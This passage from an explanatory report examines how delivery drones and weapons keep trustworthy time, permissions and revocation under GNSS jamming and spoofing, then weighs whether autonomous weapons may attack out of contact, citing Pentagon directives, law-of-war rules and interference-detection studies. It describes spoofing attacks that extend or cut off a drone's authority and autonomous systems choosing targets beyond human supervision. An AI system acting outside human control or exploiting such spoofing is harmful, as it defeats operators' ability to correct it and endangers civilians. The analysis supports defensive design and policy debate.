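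From then on the drone has to keep its own time, and a counter that only goes up can help. Some of these counters record the order of events, such as restarts, while others measure elapsed time by counting clock ticks. Attackers can interfere with clock counters too. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) notes that an attacker who owns a TPM, a common security chip in computers, can make its clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the slowest rate, the chip would take 89 minutes to count an hour. *SoK* (2025), a review of how far digital clocks can be trusted, adds that the protected timers in processors lack a secure way to be synchronised. A drone therefore needs a signed anchor to set the time and a protected timer, running at a rate the operator has fixed, to keep it.

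DroneUp's draft uses a simpler rule: the drone checks the capsule against its last signed anchor or the current GNSS time, whichever is later. If a capsule expired at 10:00 and the drone collected an anchor at 10:20, spoofing GNSS back to 09:30 won't make the capsule valid again, because the drone will use 10:20.

However, this protection rules out only times before the last anchor. If that anchor dates from 08:50, an attacker who can hold GNSS time at 09:30 keeps the capsule valid all day. If jamming removes GNSS time, the aircraft has only the anchor time, which never advances. The draft partly covers these cases with a second measure, in which the aircraft compares GNSS time with the counter in its secure element. A sudden jump puts the aircraft into a "time-degraded" state, which it broadcasts to anyone checking it. This warns observers, but the draft does not specify which time the aircraft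 should use afterwards.

A false jump forward exploits the rule directly, because the false time is the later one. If an attacker moved the medical drone's GNSS time from 10:10 to 10:40, the drone would treat its permission to deliver, which ends at 10:35, as expired. It would then divert to a field near kilometre 10 or 15, where a thief could be waiting for the medicines. The error ends when the spoofing stops, because only a signed anchor can raise the stored minimum time. If the latest GNSS time could also raise that minimum, the drone would keep refusing valid envelopes after the spoofing stopped, much as the airliner's systems kept rejecting valid certificates.

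A better rule for a short flight is to collect an anchor at the depot, add the time elapsed on the protected timer, and never let GNSS override the result. The timer's drift over 25 minutes is negligible, so GNSS time adds almost no benefit and gives attackers an opening. If the drone restarts in the air and the timer loses its count, the drone can establish only that the time is later than the last value it saved, so it should treat its permission to deliver as expired. On longer trips, the operator also has to decide how old an anchor may become, which Lamprecht leaves open.

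### Revocation and expiry

An operator who changes their mind normally sends a revocation. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) describes a design in which the ground station raises a counter, names the drone it is excluding, signs the message with ML-DSA and broadcasts it, encrypted with a key that all active drones share. The signature makes forgery very hard, but a drone still has to receive the message to act on it. DroneUp's capsule refers to a snapshot of the revocation list for the aircraft to check, but the snapshot covers only revocations made before it was taken.

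Revocation is unreliable even on the open internet. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity, began offering all its users certificates that last only 160 hours. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, gives unreliable revocation as one of the reasons. ISRG, the parent organisation of Let's Encrypt, planned to leave revocation addresses out of these certificates. The whole industry is moving slowly towards shorter lifetimes. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says that industry rules will limit web certificates to 47 days from March 2029, but the vast majority of its own still last 90. There is a stronger case for relying on expiry with a jammed drone, because it can't receive a revocation at all. But short lifetimes are also a bigger drawback for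 the drone, because it can't renew its certificate while jammed, whereas a website can renew at any time.

For example, a vehicle has permission to operate from 09:00 to 10:00. It loses contact just after 09:08, and the operator withdraws the permission at 09:12. The vehicle can't receive the withdrawal, so its authority lasts until 10:00, 48 minutes after the operator withdrew it. With a 10-minute permission last renewed at 09:08, its authority would end at 09:18, 6 minutes after the withdrawal. The table compares several permission lifetimes for a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second.

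| Permission | Ends at | Unwanted authority after 09:12 | Distance covered in that time | Longest outage from 09:08 before the task ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 09:00 to 10:00 | 10:00 | 48 min | 58 km | 52 min |
| Renewable, 20 min | 09:28 | 16 min | 19 km | 20 min |
| Renewable, 10 min | 09:18 | 6 min | 7 km | 10 min |
| Renewable, 5 min | 09:13 | 1 min | 1 km | 5 min |

The last column shows the drawback of expiry. A vehicle with a 10-minute permission abandons its task in any longer outage, even if the operator had no objection to the task. The 19-minute interference over the Netherlands would have ended the mission of every such vehicle with more than 10 minutes left when the interference began.

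Frequent renewal recovers some of this loss. If the vehicle renews its 10-minute permission only every 4 minutes, an outage just before a renewal leaves it with 6 minutes. If it renews every few seconds, an outage always leaves it with almost the full 10 minutes, and the unwanted authority still can't exceed 10. The medical drone's limit of 20 minutes without contact works the same way, because each contact restarts the count. Only a signed message should restart it, or an attacker with a radio could keep the drone flying indefinitely.

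Renewals need a key that stays online and signs every few minutes, which makes it easier to steal than a key that a manager uses once a day. The issuer can reduce the danger by letting the renewal key only extend the time, and never beyond the end of the original envelope. A thief could then prolong a flight but couldn't move its corridor. If each renewal states when it expires, a recorded copy is useless after that time.

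### Leases

Permissions that expire by themselves have a long history in computing. Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989) addresses networks in which each workstation keeps local copies of files from a central server. A workstation has to know that its copy is still current, but asking the server every time is slow. The paper proposes a lease, which gives its holder specified rights for a limited period. For, say, 10 seconds, the workstation may use its copy without asking, and the server will not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the server can't reach the workstation, it waits until the lease expires and then allows the change. emptysqua.re's *Leases*, a later review, describes the paper as apparently the starting point for timed leases in distributed systems.

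Gray and Cheriton also describe a later version of the Andrew file system, which in effect granted leases that never expired and relied on the server to notify workstations of changes. When communication failed, the server went ahead with changes anyway, and a workstation could keep using an outdated file without knowing. A check every ten minutes limited the damage. A jammed drone with an hour-long permission could likewise keep acting on that permission without knowing it was outdated.

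In their calculations, a 10-second lease cut file-checking traffic to a tenth of what it was without leases. The server's total load was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, partly because messages took milliseconds and failures were rare. Jamming can last for many minutes, so a drone needs a much longer lease, and its operator has to accept that the drone may keep its authority for longer than the operator wants.

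Their analysis of clocks applies better to drones. A holder whose clock runs slow is dangerous, because it keeps using a lease that has expired on the server. A fast clock only makes a workstation send some extra messages, whereas it may make a drone land in a field. That carries some risk, but a slow clock is still usually worse. They also note that the two sides don't need to agree on the time of day if the lease is a duration and the clocks drift by a known, limited amount. A drone with no trustworthy date could therefore still obey a permission for "10 minutes". It should count from the moment it sent its request, because an attacker can delay the reply.

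Expiry lets the server reassign a file without hearing from the workstation, and an operator would like to reassign a flight corridor in the same way. But a workstation can stop using a file instantly, whereas the medical drone may be 5 km, over four minutes' flight, from the first site on its list when its permission to deliver ends. Expiry therefore leaves its permission to land in place, and the operator has to keep the corridor clear for a while afterwards.

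*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) requires a short-lived confirmation token for its most dangerous commands, including cutting the motors. Landing and returning to the launch point need no token, so a failed exchange can't delay an emergency recovery. Likewise, an expired envelope or a doubtful clock should end only the delivery, leaving the drone able to land or return. The drone should also keep identifying itself. In DroneUp's draft, the secure element refuses to sign identity broadcasts if the time appears to be earlier than the last anchor, so a drone with a wrong clock could land in a field and be unable to prove to the police whose it is.

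### A command system for army vehicles

*Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a design developed for the Portuguese Army that uses both revocation and expiry. It separates identity from permission. An offline authority gives each command terminal, control station and vehicle a long-lived certificate that proves its identity. The tactical commander then signs mission credentials, each containing the public keys of two parties, the operations one may perform on the other, and the credential's start and end times. The commander can move control of a vehicle from one station to another without replacing any identity certificates.

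To withdraw a credential, the commander broadcasts a signed revocation list, and every unit that receives it passes it on. The lists also expire. A unit accepts a new credential only if it holds a current list, so an attacker can't keep it on an old list forever by blocking new ones. In the described procedure, the unit checks this when a credential arrives, so a connection that is already running probably continues until its own credential expires. If jamming blocks new lists until a vehicle's list expires, the vehicle can't accept a new controller until it receives a fresh list.

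To stop an attacker from replaying recorded commands, every message carries a timestamp and a code that only a holder of the connection's secret key can compute. The receiver discards duplicates and anything outside a 400-millisecond window. This works only if the clocks at both ends agree closely. The units compare clocks when they connect, and the design relies on any later difference staying small.

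The delays measured in the tests suggest the window is too tight for slow radios. Over the army's tactical radios, a message and its reply took 840 to 968 milliseconds. If the two directions are equally slow, each message takes 420 to 484 milliseconds and should arrive too late. Yet average losses were no higher than 1.29%, and the paper doesn't explain why they were so low. Widening the window would help on slow links but give an attacker longer to repeat a command.

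Rebolo and colleagues estimated that revoking one station's control and connecting another took about 0.3 seconds when every link used Wi-Fi, and 1.2 to 1.8 seconds when tactical radio linked the commander to the control stations. Setting up a direct connection between commander and control station took 0.3 seconds over Wi-Fi and 16 seconds over radio. Each average comes from seven runs. A tablet computer stood in for the vehicle and always had a Wi-Fi link to its control station, and the tests included no jamming. The results are good evidence that revocation is fast when the message gets through, but they don't show what happens if the message is blocked.

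### Evidence about the software

A signature protects the limits, but altered autopilot software could ignore them. Remote attestation checks the software itself. A security chip signs a record of what a computer is running, and another program compares the record with an approved list. This evidence also goes out of date, because the software may be altered after the record is signed.

*Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly attestation loses its usefulness. In the test, an emergency vehicle approaches a junction and requests a green light. A roadside computer must decide before the vehicle arrives, and it needs recent evidence that its own software is intact. A driving simulator supplied the vehicle and the junction, but the microcontroller on the vehicle's side, the roadside computer, its security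 chip and the network were real.

The system grants the request only if the software passes the integrity check, the evidence is recent enough, and the decision arrives in time. If it refuses, the system reports which condition failed. An ordinary yes-or-no check would accept stale evidence.

The time available is the vehicle's distance divided by its speed, and Nikou and colleagues required the evidence to be no older than that. In 50 runs without extra network traffic, 95% of decisions took no more than 0.559 seconds. The shortest distance at which a request can succeed is therefore:

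distance = speed × (0.559 seconds + age of the evidence at the request)

At 110 km/h this gives 17 metres with fresh evidence, 78 metres with evidence 2 seconds old, and 323 metres with evidence 10 seconds old. Of 60 calculated combinations of distance, speed and timing, 46 worked when the roadside computer refreshed its evidence every 2 seconds, but only 24 worked when it refreshed every 10 seconds. Keeping the 2-second interval but making every decision five times slower left 27. Refreshing five times less often therefore mattered about as much as processing five times more slowly, and an operator can change the refresh interval without buying new hardware.

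The exact distances apply only to this equipment, and the study calculated the age of the evidence instead of measuring it. The checking program also ran on the computer it was checking, so an attacker who took over the whole machine could have suppressed a bad result. Heavy network traffic slowed decisions by 27% on average, though in only seven runs. So an attacker who can't forge evidence may still be able to delay a decision until it is useless.

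A jammed drone can't send anyone evidence that its software is unaltered. The issuer can check the software just before signing the envelope, but that check is 25 minutes old by the time the drone reaches the hospital. A separate chip on the drone could repeat the check during the flight. This would protect people only if the chip could also take control away from altered software, which could otherwise ignore a failed check.

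### Captured vehicles and keys

Someone who finds a drone after it has landed has time to take it apart. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes small drones as especially vulnerable to capture by attackers who extract their keys or reprogram them. How much the attacker gains depends on which keys the drone carried.

Drones should never carry the issuer's private key. With only the public key, a captor can check envelopes but can't sign new ones, which is the main reason to use public-key signatures here. If the issuer and the fleet shared one secret key instead, anyone who captured a single drone could forge envelopes for all the others.

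The drone carries its own private key to sign its broadcasts and flight records. A secure element makes that key hard to copy, though someone who captures the drone may still be able to make the chip sign false messages. The Portuguese design offers less protection. Its central authority generates each unit's private key and distributes it with the configuration files, and the threat analysis assumes that an enemy who captures a unit can extract the key. In the 2026 revocation scheme for drones, anyone who extracted the shared group key could read the group's encrypted broadcasts until the next key change, but couldn't forge a revocation without the ground station's signing key.

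Shorter-lived keys limit the damage from a captured drone. *TBRD* (2025), a system for authenticating the identity broadcasts of drones, creates a new chain of keys for each mission. Before take-off, the software hashes a random secret repeatedly and registers the last value. In flight it uses the values as keys, in reverse order, and reveals each one shortly after using it. A receiver hashes the revealed key to check that it leads to the registered value. Nobody can reverse the hash, so nobody can work out later keys from those already revealed. Authenticating a message took about 10 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for a digital signature. A captor could misuse the rest of that mission's keys but none from later missions. Receivers need roughly accurate clocks, because anyone can use a key once it is public.

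None of this protects the captured drone. Its captor can replace the flight computer and fly it without an envelope. The operator can only protect the other vehicles, by telling them to stop trusting the captured one. Jammed vehicles will not receive that message and will go on trusting the captured drone until its credentials expire, which is a reason to keep a vehicle's certificate short-lived as well as its permissions. Lamprecht suggests renewing aircraft certificates at every routine check-in. A thief who took the medical drone would gain an envelope for one airframe that stops authorising deliveries at 10:35. The flight manager's signing key would be far more useful, since whoever stole it could approve flights for every drone that accepts it.

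## Deciding whether a weapon may attack while out of contact

If the medical drone acts on an outdated envelope, it will probably deliver late or land in the wrong field, but a weapon that acts on an outdated permission may kill people whom nobody meant to attack. Armed forces still want weapons that keep working under jamming, because a weapon that needs a live link is useless against an opponent who can cut it. Whether such a weapon should be allowed to attack depends largely on how much it still has to decide after it loses contact.

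### Completing, searching and choosing freely

A weapon that is out of contact might only be completing an attack on a target that a person chose while the link was working. It might instead be carrying out a bounded search, where a person has set an area, a period and a class of target, and the weapon attacks any target it finds within those limits. Or it might choose its targets without any such bounds.

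The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. Its most important distinction is between completing an attack and searching for targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a particular model. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that looks for any tank of a given model within a set boundary is therefore autonomous, however small the area.

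The distinction between completing an attack and searching for a target also determines whether a weapon can comply with Blycha and colleagues' rule that a learned component may narrow authority but never widen it. A weapon that is completing an attack can comply, because its recognition software only has to call off the attack if the object no longer looks like the chosen target. A searching weapon can't, because it attacks only when its software classifies an object no person has looked at as belonging to the permitted class, and that classification releases the force.

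Some operations begin with a target chosen by the commander but may end with the weapon choosing its own. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The Pentagon's directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one. At 30 km/h, a tank could have moved 10 km in those 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres, along with other vehicles the commander never saw. Searching that area would have little connection with the commander's decision to attack the original formation.

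The line between targets chosen by a person and targets chosen by software can also blur before launch. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software in the command system increasingly selects targets, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover that software. An officer might approve a list of targets that software compiled, with only seconds to look at each. If a weapon then loses contact and strikes one of them, it is formally completing an attack that a person chose, though that person may have exercised little judgement.

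### American rules from 2012 to 2023

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost its link could finish an attack on a selected target but could not choose another itself. A 2017 revision changed only titles and references.

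The clause stopped a semi-autonomous weapon from becoming autonomous when its link failed, but did not cover weapons designed as autonomous from the start. Three senior officials had to approve those before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for supervised defence against sudden attacks and for non-lethal measures against equipment, such as electronic attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to several news reports.

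The clause does not appear anywhere in the 2023 text. The nearest equivalent is a more general rule. In 2012, it required every weapon under the directive to complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator, or else end the engagement or seek further human input. The Department of Defense added geographic area and other relevant constraints to the rule in 2023. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the officials must check before development that the design complies.

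A weapon without a link can't obtain further input, so it has to stop once it can't stay within the intended time and area. The rule doesn't require contact inside those limits, and it doesn't set a maximum for either one. A commander who intends a six-hour search of 200 square kilometres could comply with this rule as easily as one who intends a ten-minute search of two square kilometres.

How much protection was lost with the old clause is debatable. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously, so a drone programmed to look for new targets when its link fails still needs review. The loss is greater for unintended behaviour. The 2012 clause required weapons to be designed not to pick new targets after losing contact. The 2023 text replaces this flat requirement with a judgement about risk. It lists jamming, spoofing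 and degraded communications among the causes of "failure", and calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives.

Autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles are exempt from senior review if an operator can step in and stop them. In 2023 the Department of Defense extended this exemption to weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, provided they target objects and not people. The supervisor of a crewless ship is elsewhere, so jamming can cut off supervision during an attack. Neither version of the directive has an express rule on whether a supervised weapon must hold its fire once contact is lost.

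All versions of the directive require designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither the old nor the new directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness is deliberate. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning differs between weapons and circumstances. It adds that human judgement covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A commander can make all these decisions before launch, so on the American reading a bounded search without a communications link can be lawful policy if the reviewers approve it. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, although Congress must now be notified of each waiver.

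### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. One could still exist, because the law requires the department to notify Congress's defence committees of a change within 30 days but not to publish it, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

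The memorandum does not address lost communications, but it requires military AI to be controllable and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a weapon that is out of contact. The definition therefore rules out a search without a communications link if it applies at every moment of use, but if it applies only to the design, a weapon that people can control whenever the radio works would meet it. Unless an update settles which reading applies, the main question about jamming will stay open.

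Other changes point towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the unpublished April 2026 revision of the doctrine that governs how American forces pick targets. A new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Monitoring needs a link just as approval does, so this model also leaves open whether a jammed weapon may attack.

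A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Read literally, this would allow a weapon to complete an attack but not to conduct a bounded search. However, the official was describing current practice to the press, and the published directive contains no such prohibition.

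The department is also pressing suppliers to drop their own restrictions. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The department then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. If contracts no longer impose such limits, only the law and the department's own directive will. A week after the June memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, warning that a rapid rewrite of the directive could endanger American and allied forces. He asked what would offset those risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force.

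### Weapons that have worked without a link

Bounded search predates the current debate. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radars by itself, which, according to Just Security, arguably makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A working radar can be identified by its transmissions, so it is far easier to recognise than, say, a military truck.

Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that carries its own warhead and can wait over an area), could pursue a selected target after losing the data connection, which is completing an attack. The more recent case of Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, is harder to classify. Ukrainian operators used their screens to select groups of targets at airfields deep inside Russia, and the drones could continue without a signal and use their cameras to rank targets. Whether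 this was still completing an attack depends on how precisely the operators had marked each group.

In Libya's second civil war, government forces used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against convoys and retreating fighters. A 2021 UN report discussed the possibility that the drones had attacked without a data connection to their operators, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out precision strikes. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, as able to find, select and attack targets where jamming blocks radio control. CSIS is inconsistent about whether Russia has fielded fully autonomous weapons. It says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself and that Russia is closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous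 systems.

Much of this evidence concerns what a weapon could do, and some of it comes from a party to the war. Examining a wreck may reveal the software on board without revealing whether a person had chosen the target before the link failed. Neither Just Security nor CSIS gives an error rate for attacks without contact, the figure that would help most in deciding whether to allow them.

A clearer example of a bounded search is a September 2026 test in which a Swedish drone reportedly chose its own target inside an area that a person had drawn. Such a test can show that a drone stays within a boundary and recognises the intended kind of object. It is much weaker evidence about wrongful attacks unless the area also contains civilian vehicles, people and decoys, and testers jam both the drone's navigation and its communications link.

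### The argument for advance permission

Supporters of letting weapons attack while out of contact argue that requiring a live link for every attack lets an enemy stop the weapons by jamming it. CSIS calls the link the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share, because most of them crash or drift off course if jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. Losing the use of these weapons would endanger the soldiers who depend on them, and might also endanger civilians if the force turned to cruder weapons such as unguided shells. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover those shells, which can't call off an attack if a bus drives up.

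On this view, a human still makes the decision when permission is given in advance, but makes it earlier. An officer who sets the class of target, the area and the period has decided what to attack and accepts responsibility for it. Commanders have long fired missiles that they could not recall, and the directive treats "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous. The American government also argues that automation may make attacks more accurate. A 2018 white paper cited by the Congressional Research Service says that automated identification and tracking can reduce the risk to civilians.

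The comparison with a missile is persuasive when the weapon is completing an attack, but weaker when it has to search for a target. A gunner who fires at a building knows which building it is and can find out who is nearby. An officer who authorises a search approves a description of the target, without knowing which object the weapon will attack, where it will be or what will be next to it. The attack may come hours after anyone last looked.

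Advance permission also requires more thorough testing and monitoring, since nobody can correct a mistake as it happens, but recent evidence on both is discouraging. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a report of 14 October by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which surveyed one official from each of 10 military AI projects, out of more than 300. Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons. But according to Liang, the Pentagon's independent testing office also faces a proposed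 budget cut of two-thirds, at a time when the case for trusting weapons out of contact is coming to depend on its work.

### The argument for keeping attacks cancellable

Opponents rely on three rules of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The third rule, set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding.

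Each of these judgements depends on facts that can change after launch. Soldiers may surrender, an ambulance may stop beside a tank, or a ceasefire may begin. Proportionality is especially hard to settle in advance because the military advantage can also change. Destroying a bridge may matter greatly while an enemy column is approaching but hardly at all once the column has crossed. Onboard sensors might detect an ambulance, but they cannot detect this change in the bridge's military value.

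An approval can quickly become outdated, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a target is alone when a commander approves the attack, and that in every minute afterwards there is a 1% chance that civilians arrive and stay. The probability that the target is still alone is 99% after one minute, 82% after 20 minutes and 30% after two hours. If the weapon's own camera check detects nine in ten arrivals, the chance that it attacks with civilians present falls from 18% to about 2% at 20 minutes, and from 70% to 7% at two hours. A good onboard check therefore reduces the risk a lot. A short time limit on the approval does too, and it doesn't depend on how well the software performs in smoke or darkness.

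Supporters can reply that the law doesn't require every weapon to be recallable, because the duty to cancel an attack arises when new facts become apparent and can't oblige a commander to stop a shell already in the air. That reading is fair for a flight of seconds or minutes. It is less convincing if a commander knowingly gives up the ability to act on new facts by sending a weapon to search for hours where jamming is likely.

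Area limits have the same weakness as the medical drone's corridor, because jamming or spoofing can give a weapon a false position. The drone's permitted acts are harmless in most places, but an attack is not. A weapon that can no longer establish its position can't confirm that it is obeying the geographic half of the 2023 rule, so it should treat its permission to attack as suspended. Withholding fire is also nearly always physically possible, unlike stopping in mid-air.

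The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian guardian of the laws of war, is less opposed to autonomous weapons than its reputation suggests and would allow some within limits. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and on those that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which they are used, for example by confining them to places without civilians. Pre-authorised limits could cover all of these. But the ICRC also wants people to supervise the weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time, which pre-authorised limits can't provide once jamming has cut the link.

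The remaining disagreement is therefore mainly about bounded search, where the setting matters a great deal. In a ten-minute search for warships in an empty stretch of sea, a human supervisor would notice little that the weapon would overlook. In a two-hour search for trucks around a town, a supervisor could notice much more, so the opponents have the better argument there. Letting a weapon choose targets without limits on time or area does not meet even the current American directive. The supporters' argument about advance decisions does not defend it either, because no one has made the decision in advance.

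### Attempts at a binding rule

In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. Liang reports that weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, which could eventually supply the missing error rates. Like the White House's definition of controllability, these requirements would bar attacks without contact only if they apply during jamming and not just to the weapon's design. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate's text.

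International talks on lethal autonomous weapons have run since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and since 2017 in a formal group of governmental experts. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result, and states have still not agreed on a definition of these weapons. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a preemptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not support a ban. In 2023 it instead issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

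The UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty prohibiting fully autonomous weapons. In July 2026, Just Security judged that progress had been modest and the main goals remained unmet, largely because states disagree about how to define these weapons. The expert group was due to report to a review conference of the convention in November 2026. If a treaty defined autonomy by whether a person chose the specific target, it would restrict bounded search even with a working link. If it instead defined autonomy by whether a person can still intervene, the same weapon's legal status would depend on whether someone is jamming it.

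## Recognising denial and staying inside the limits

A rule that applies only during jamming, whether for a weapon or a delivery drone, depends on the vehicle detecting the jamming. The vehicle must also estimate how far off its position estimate may be. It must do both using receivers and sensors that the interference may already have affected.

### Missed messages

Losing the command link is easier to recognise than losing GNSS. A drone and its ground station regularly send each other a short status message called a heartbeat. Many small drones use the MAVLink message format. According to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, radio links typically carry one heartbeat a second, and each side treats the other as disconnected after missing four or five. The medical drone flies 100 metres in the five seconds it takes to miss five heartbeats.

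The number of messages the drone must miss in a row before it treats the link as lost is a compromise between false alarms and delay. If the radio loses one message in ten at random, the drone will miss two in a row more than a dozen times on a 25-minute leg, but it will miss five in a row on only about one leg in 75. Real losses come in bursts, for example when a hill blocks the signal, so an operator has to measure them along the actual route. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a further delay after the timeout, in which the aircraft normally holds its position for a set number of seconds, in case contact returns, before flying home or landing.

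A heartbeat shows only that a radio is transmitting, so an unsigned one shouldn't restart the envelope's 20-minute limit on time without contact.

### Signal strength and receiver gain

A GNSS receiver often shows signs of jamming before it stops producing a position. Satellite signals arrive weaker than the background noise, so the receiver's gain, the amount by which it amplifies its input, normally stays nearly constant. A jammer adds power, and the receiver lowers the gain to avoid overloading. Jamming also reduces the carrier-to-noise ratio, which measures how strongly each satellite's signal stands out from the noise. It does this for many satellites at once, whereas a building usually affects only those in one part of the sky.

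*GNSS Jamming Detection with Automatic Gain Control (AGC) and Carrier-to-Noise Ratio Density* (Kazim, Darwich and Marais, 2026) compared the two signs on a commercial receiver. The test replayed satellite signals recorded along a railway in south-western France and added seven 30-second bursts of jamming, each 5 decibels (about three times) stronger than the last. A detector based on gain caught all seven. One based on the carrier-to-noise ratio missed the two weakest and had a false alarm rate of 23%, probably because the receiver needed time to settle after each burst. However, the study used the gain detector's own response as the reference for correct detections, so that detector's reported lack of false alarms proves little. The test also didn't include the effect of temperature on gain.

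Measuring both power and signal quality can help to distinguish jamming from spoofing. Kriezis, Chen and colleagues did this at Stanford with receivers that cost less than $400 (*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*, 2025). Jamming lowers the carrier-to-noise ratio by about 1 decibel for every decibel of added power. The ratio stays higher than this relationship predicts during spoofing, because some of the added power comes from false signals that the receiver is tracking.

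Their detector raises an alarm when received power rises 1.92 decibels, or about 55%, above its normal level. They chose this threshold to give one false alarm in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At that rate, the medical drone would have a false alarm on about one leg in 670.

The detector was tested in 2024 at Jammertest, an annual trial in Norway where the organisers deliberately jam and spoof receivers. It correctly identified whether interference was present more than 99% of the time. It was much worse at recognising spoofing, which it labelled correctly 53% to 67% of the time with signals from a geostationary satellite and almost never with ordinary GPS signals. In some tests the receiver never locked on to the false signals, so the detector had nothing to classify.

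The drone can stop using GNSS before it knows whether it is being jammed or spoofed, because that is the first step in both cases. The drone's movement is a bigger problem. The Norwegian tests used receivers at fixed sites, where 30 minutes of undisturbed data is enough to establish the normal level. A drone crosses farmland and towns with different levels of background noise, so it would probably need a higher threshold and would miss some weak interference.

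A second GNSS receiver adds limited protection against spoofing. PX4 can compare two receivers and, by default, reports a fault if their horizontal positions differ by more than 5 metres for two seconds in flight. This catches a broken receiver, but a spoofer's signal reaches both antennas on a small drone and will probably give both receivers nearly the same false position.

### Comparing GNSS with onboard sensors

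Inertial sensors don't use radio, so they provide a better comparison. A Kalman filter usually combines their data with GNSS. It predicts the drone's position from its last estimate and the measured accelerations, compares the prediction with the new GNSS position, and moves its estimate part of the way towards GNSS. The difference between the GNSS position and the prediction is called the innovation. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes it as the typical detection metric and includes a study that applied it to three smartphones, so the method doesn't depend on expensive sensors.

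A 10-metre innovation may be normal for a poor receiver and alarming for a good one. The test therefore divides the innovation by its expected size:

q = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν, with an alarm if q > threshold

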